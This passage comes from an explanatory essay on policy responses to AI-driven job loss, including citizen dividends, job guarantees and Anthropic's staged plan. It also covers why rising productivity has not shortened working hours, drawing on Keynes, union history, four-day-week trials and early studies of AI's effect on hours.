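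Jarow liked that such a dividend could grow with the economy, but it could also shrink. If AI shares lost half their value while companies went on replacing staff, payments would fall just when citizens needed more money. Gale also saw a practical problem, because people would move their money into whatever the tax left out, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that companies are easier to tax than people, since companies have a share price.

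Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 goes much further and would give the public half of the largest US AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports a dividend of $1,000. A 5% return on $7 trillion would cover roughly that sum for every American once a year, whereas the OpenResearch winners received it every month. Vice President JD Vance said President Trump also supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

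The effect of a job guarantee depends almost entirely on the wage. Gale pointed out that guaranteeing jobs at $7.25 an hour is a very different policy from guaranteeing them at $15. Two parents working full time at $15 would earn $62,400 a year, more than any of the cash plans would pay them, but they would each need $25 an hour to reach Jarow's living wage.

| Income for two adults and two children | A year | Share of $104,000 |
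|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month, adults only | $24,000 | 23% |
| Altman's fund, adults only | $27,000 | 26% |
| Two guaranteed jobs at $7.25 an hour | $30,160 | 29% |
| $1,000 a month for all four | $48,000 | 46% |
| Two guaranteed jobs at $15 an hour | $62,400 | 60% |

Gale preferred to combine a UBI with wage subsidies, in which the government tops up low pay. Porter also favours wage subsidies, which reward work. But as Santens objects, they give nothing to people without earnings, and mass unemployment would leave a great many people in that position.

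By 2026 the heads of AI companies had moved closer to Jarow's view. According to Knight, Altman told The Atlantic in May that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough by themselves, and wanted citizens to own part of the wealth AI creates or have a share of computing power. Amodei would consider a UBI only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, and would pay for it by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains.

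His company's plan, set out in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has three stages. At about 5% unemployment, the government would offer retraining grants, insurance against lower pay, and investment accounts that could include stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. Basic income is one option in the last stage, if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. This is nearly the opposite of Jarow's position, since he wanted cash to address existing poverty and doubted that it could cope with mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in April 2026, below the level for Anthropic's first stage.

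## Why has higher productivity not brought shorter hours?

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries might work only fifteen hours a week within a century. He expected technology and investment to raise living standards between four and eight times. People would then have enough, and their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom. According to IPPR's *Keynes and our grandchildren*, his prediction assumed that no unforeseen war broke out and that the population didn't grow too fast.

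The world then fought its largest war, and its population quadrupled. Living standards in the United States and Britain still rose within the range Keynes predicted, but the usual full-time week in the United States is 40 hours, about the same as in 1940. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Kaushik Basu argues that Keynes was wrong about leisure, but that his hope for a fairer society matters more now that AI threatens jobs.

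A 15-hour week was a reasonable guess at the time. In his October 2023 article on the four-day week, Jarow noted that the average week in American manufacturing had fallen from over 70 hours in 1830 to roughly 40 in 1930. Another century at the same pace would have led to a week of about ten hours. The trend was a little weaker than these figures suggest, because by 1930 the Depression had begun and factories were cutting shifts for lack of orders.

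### The thirty-hour bill

Jarow draws much of his history from Benjamin Hunnicutt, a professor of leisure studies whom he interviewed for his podcast. In his 2020 newsletter *Against Time Inequality*, Jarow described leisure for all as the greatest promise of economic progress between 1830 and 1930.

In 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job, the Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week. Its supporters wanted to spread the remaining work among more people. President Franklin Roosevelt supported the bill at first, but industry opposed it and he turned to a 40-hour week. A 1938 law made employers pay extra for hours above a weekly limit, which fell to 40 in 1940. Politicians now aimed to find everyone a full-time job, and weekly hours stopped falling.

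Vice President Richard Nixon still voiced the old hope during the 1956 election campaign. He spoke of a "not too distant" future in which machines would do the exhausting work, according to Maxwell School's *Benanav Speaks With the Washington Post About the Four-Day Workweek* (2024).

### Who gets the gain?

Suppose a firm has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week, and new software raises their hourly output by 25%. The firm can now produce the same amount in 320 hours a week instead of 400. All ten could work 32 hours for the same weekly pay. They could also keep their hours, produce more and earn more. Or the owner could dismiss two of them and keep a fifth of the wage bill as profit. The software allows all three, so people have to choose among them.

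Jarow argued that workers' bargaining power determines whether higher productivity leads to shorter hours. When unions were strong and wages rose with productivity, he wrote, workers could take part of the gain as free time. Workers' power has since shrunk, and employers have decided what to do with the gain. Aaron Benanav, a sociologist whom Jarow interviewed, said most of the gain had ended up as higher profits and more inequality.

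The economist Alex Tabarrok is more relaxed about AI. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), he points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week amount to the same reduction in work. Americans' working hours have already fallen by that much, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 now, without anywhere near 40% of workers losing their jobs. But Jarow's argument is about which of the two outcomes happens, and they affect people very differently. If the firm above keeps eight people on full hours, two have no wage, while if it keeps all ten on 32 hours at full pay, the owner saves nothing.

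Even modest productivity growth would allow a large cut in hours. At 1.5% a year, output per hour rises by 25% in fifteen years, enough for a four-day week without loss of weekly pay. Workers who took half the gain as time and half as money would reach a four-day week in about thirty years. US output per hour has more than doubled since the early 1970s, which is more growth than either option requires.

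Economists disagree about how much of the gains from higher productivity went to the rich. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares two estimates of the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and benefits. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that it rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter find that it rose only from 8% to 9%.

Neither estimate fully supports Benanav. By the first, the share of income going to everyone outside the top 1% fell from 91% to 85%. US output per person roughly tripled over the same period, so if incomes kept pace, average income in the bottom 99% rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. That average includes surgeons and corporate lawyers, so a typical worker gained less. Still, people outside the top 1% received much of the gain as money, so profits at the top can't be the whole reason hours stopped falling.

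### Do people simply prefer the money?

Many economists would say that workers chose more money over more time off. If someone's pay rises from $20 an hour to $30, they can earn their old income in two thirds of the time, but each hour off now costs them $30 in lost pay. People kept finding new things to buy, from air travel to bigger houses, whereas Keynes had assumed they would eventually have most of what they wanted and choose to work less.

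This explanation assumes that people can choose their hours. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) describes how neoclassical (mainstream) economists have treated work as a burden and technical progress as giving people more opportunity to choose less of it. Jarow called the idea that workers freely pick their balance of work and leisure "loopy". Few people can tell their boss they would like to work an hour and a half less, and many couldn't afford the lost pay.

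The philosopher Julie Rose objects on different grounds in *Free Time* (2017). She argues that free time is a resource people need, as they need money, and that a fair distribution of income doesn't guarantee a fair distribution of time. A nurse and an accountant on the same salary may have very different amounts of free time.

Other economists stress that people get more than pay from work. Korinek (2022) lists structure, purpose and meaning among the benefits, and adds that work may also support social ties and political stability. If so, governments might have a reason to encourage work, though he expects it would be better in the long run to provide these things in other ways. His argument is much stronger against a life without work than against a four-day week, because people working four days keep their colleagues and sense of purpose.

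Comparing Europe with the United States offers a test of both explanations. In the early 1970s, workers in France and West Germany put in about as many hours a year as Americans. In recent OECD figures, Americans average about 1,800 hours, the French about 1,500 and Germans about 1,340. Part of the gap is because many Germans, especially women, work part time. But full-time workers in Europe also get longer holidays. European Union law guarantees them at least four weeks of paid leave, while US federal law guarantees none.

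Working hours have diverged widely among countries with similar technology, which wouldn't have happened if people everywhere preferred money to time or needed 40 hours of work a week to feel useful. Edward Prescott, in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004), attributed the gap to higher European taxes, which reduce take-home pay from an extra hour of work. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote replied in *Work and Leisure in the US and Europe* (2005) that unions and labour regulation explain more of the difference. They also thought that time off is worth more when friends and family have it too, so a gap that began with union contracts may have grown as taking more time off became customary.

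The sociologist Juliet Schor noted in an episode of the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Mostly Economics* (2025) that people work longer hours in more unequal countries. Weak unions could cause both the inequality and the long hours. But people might also work more to keep up with richer neighbours, in which case the pressure comes from other households as well as employers.

### Unions and the power to say no

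A single firm that pays 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work raises its hourly wage costs by 25%. If its staff don't produce more per hour, competitors can undercut it. Sectoral bargaining avoids this because every employer in the industry has to accept the same terms, although foreign competitors don't. West German metalworkers went on strike in 1984 for a 35-hour week, and their union, IG Metall, had won it across most of the industry by 1995.

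In 2018 the same union won shift workers, parents and carers the right to swap an annual payment for eight extra days off. More than 200,000 people applied for the time off and many others kept the money, which gives some evidence of what workers want. Jarow wanted workers to have this kind of choice.

American workers are far from having such a choice. Benanav told Jarow that the United States had never really achieved sectoral bargaining, and union coverage is near its historic low. The old unions were strongest in manufacturing, and the LPE Project's *Regulating Hours, Dismantling Work* (2026) describes how those middle-class jobs have given way to low-wage and high-wage service jobs. Café workers are harder to organise than car workers because they are spread across many small workplaces.

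Jarow therefore wanted unconditional benefits to strengthen individual workers too. He borrowed the term "exit option" from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between complaining about an organisation from inside ("voice") and leaving it ("exit"). A union gives workers a voice, but their threat to leave is only credible if they can survive without the job. Someone who spends $2,000 a month and has $1,000 saved can last two weeks without pay. With a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month, the same savings last a month, which is a real improvement but still gives the worker little leverage over an employer.

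Universal healthcare would let Americans leave a job without losing health coverage. Jarow also praised the generous unemployment insurance of the pandemic, but ordinary unemployment insurance seldom pays people who quit, so it helps workers who are dismissed more than those who want to leave.

In his 2020 newsletter, Jarow described a baby-bond plan by the economist Darrick Hamilton. Newborns in the wealthiest families would get $500 and those in the poorest up to $60,000, to use once they turned, say, 18. At $15 an hour, $60,000 is nearly two years of full-time pay. A young adult with that much could refuse a bad job or train for a better one. Hamilton estimated the plan would cost $100 billion, and Jarow suggested paying for it by ending tax deductions for mortgage interest and property taxes. But today's workers would get nothing, and the first recipients wouldn't reach the labour market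 for 18 years.

Governments can also shorten the working week directly. Jarow explained that Congress could make overtime pay begin after 32 hours a week instead of 40, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2024. A 40-hour week from someone on $20 an hour would then cost the employer $880 instead of $800. But the employer could pay the extra 10% and keep the same hours, or recover the money by holding back future raises. Many salaried employees also have no right to overtime pay. So even a legal limit may depend on workers being able to defend their pay.

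### Four-day weeks as a perk

Some companies have tried shorter weeks voluntarily. In 2018 the entrepreneur Andrew Barnes offered the staff of Perpetual Guardian, his finance company in New Zealand, a 32-hour week at full pay if they did the same amount of work as before. They did, and New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek* describes the change as financially neutral for the company. 4 Day Week Global later promoted the same arrangement as "100-80-100", meaning 100% of the pay for 80% of the time and 100% of the output.

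Jarow reported on a six-month British trial of the four-day week, which ended in 2022 and involved 61 companies and about 2,900 workers. Average life satisfaction rose from 6.69 to 7.56 on a ten-point scale, and resignations fell by 57% compared with the same period a year earlier. Months later, 56 of the companies still had the four-day week, and 18 of those had made it permanent. The think tank Autonomy found that at least 54 still had it after a year, and 31 of those had made it permanent.

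These numbers are impressive, but the firms volunteered for the trial rather than being assigned at random, presumably because their managers thought a shorter week would suit them. The researchers compared the same workers before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from the excitement of taking part or from Britain's recovery after the pandemic. Jarow didn't mention this weakness, though he warned that the benefits may fade and that some employers had increased surveillance and pressure to perform.

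A July 2025 study by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, has a better comparison. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that adopted a four-day week, and 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. In the four-day group, burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, with larger gains for people whose hours fell most. The comparison makes it less likely that outside events explain the results, but the four-day organisations had also volunteered.

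Care homes and hospitals can't save time by cancelling meetings. Jarow quoted an assistant nurse at a Swedish retirement home who had more energy after the home moved to six-hour days, but he left out that it had to hire extra staff to cover the shifts. Cutting hours this way requires extra funding.

Perpetual Guardian's employees got a day off by working more efficiently, and the owner gave up nothing, so the deal avoided the conflict that interested Jarow. The trials suggest that some firms can make such deals without harm, but they don't test whether workers can claim a share of past productivity growth from an owner who would rather keep it.

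Iceland comes closer. Jarow counted its public-sector trials as four-day weeks, but most participants only went from 40 hours to 35 or 36. Unions then used the results to negotiate shorter hours, or the right to arrange them, for most of the country's workforce. They had to accept much smaller cuts than in the trials, and many contracts shortened the week by about an hour or less.

### What is the free time for?

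Jarow disliked how advocates sold the four-day week as good for business. He compared it to justifying a holiday by how much work you will get done when you return. He followed the German philosopher Josef Pieper, who regarded leisure as the basis of culture and a "condition of the soul", and the poet Walt Whitman, who thought human progress went beyond economic growth. For Jarow, free time was for friendship, community, religion, art or anything else people care about for its own sake.

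Jarow also accepted that many Americans love their jobs and find identity and company in them. He saw no reason to stop those who would work 40 hours even if they could afford not to. He was concerned about people whose jobs give them little beyond a wage, and he hoped that with more time they might build new institutions to replace the churches and clubs that have declined. Michael Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, told him that people need control over their time to take part in their communities.

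There are reasons to doubt this hope about what people would do. The economist Dambisa Moyo warned in Fortune that many countries already have large numbers of young men "who are doing nothing", though unemployed men without money are a poor guide to how a paid worker would spend a free Friday. Jarow had a similar worry. In *Against Time Inequality* he wrote that modern societies invite people to drift, and he blamed schools, jobs, the media and technology designed to be addictive. If he was right, some of the extra time would go to apps whose makers already compete for people's evenings. Higher pay or a shorter week wouldn't change how those companies make money.

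### Will AI shorten the week?

In their 2025 book *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson imagine a 2050 in which AI lets most people finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay, and the public shares in AI's profits. Jarow referred to the passage in an April 2025 newsletter essay about the abundance agenda, a movement to build more housing, energy and infrastructure. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, cites the scene as an example of what is wrong with the agenda. But Klein and Thompson credit labour rights and economic reforms as well as AI, which is close to Jarow's 2023 argument, though workers would find those rights hard to win.

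The policy writer Brink Lindsey also thinks that plenty isn't enough. In the Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what?* he presents ideas from his book *The Permanent Problem*, whose subtitle calls the transition from "Mass Plenty to Mass Flourishing" uncertain. The book's title is Keynes's phrase for the question of how to live once people have enough.

So far there is little sign that AI has given its users more time off. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. People who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. Most spent that time on other tasks, and the researchers found no measurable change in recorded hours. They estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher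 earnings.

Using American time diaries, Wei Jiang and colleagues found in *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025) that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The pattern was stronger where workers had little bargaining power, and the researchers concluded that the gain often went to customers or firms rather than workers. This fits Jarow's account well, but adds that some of what workers lose goes to customers through lower prices. The study can't rule out that exposed occupations were getting busier for other reasons.

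The diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, before AI systems could do a day's programming on their own. Denmark is also an awkward case for Jarow, because AI users there didn't get shorter hours despite strong unions and industry-wide bargaining. But Danish unions usually renegotiate pay and hours every two or three years, so they had little chance to bargain over a new gain of an hour a week.
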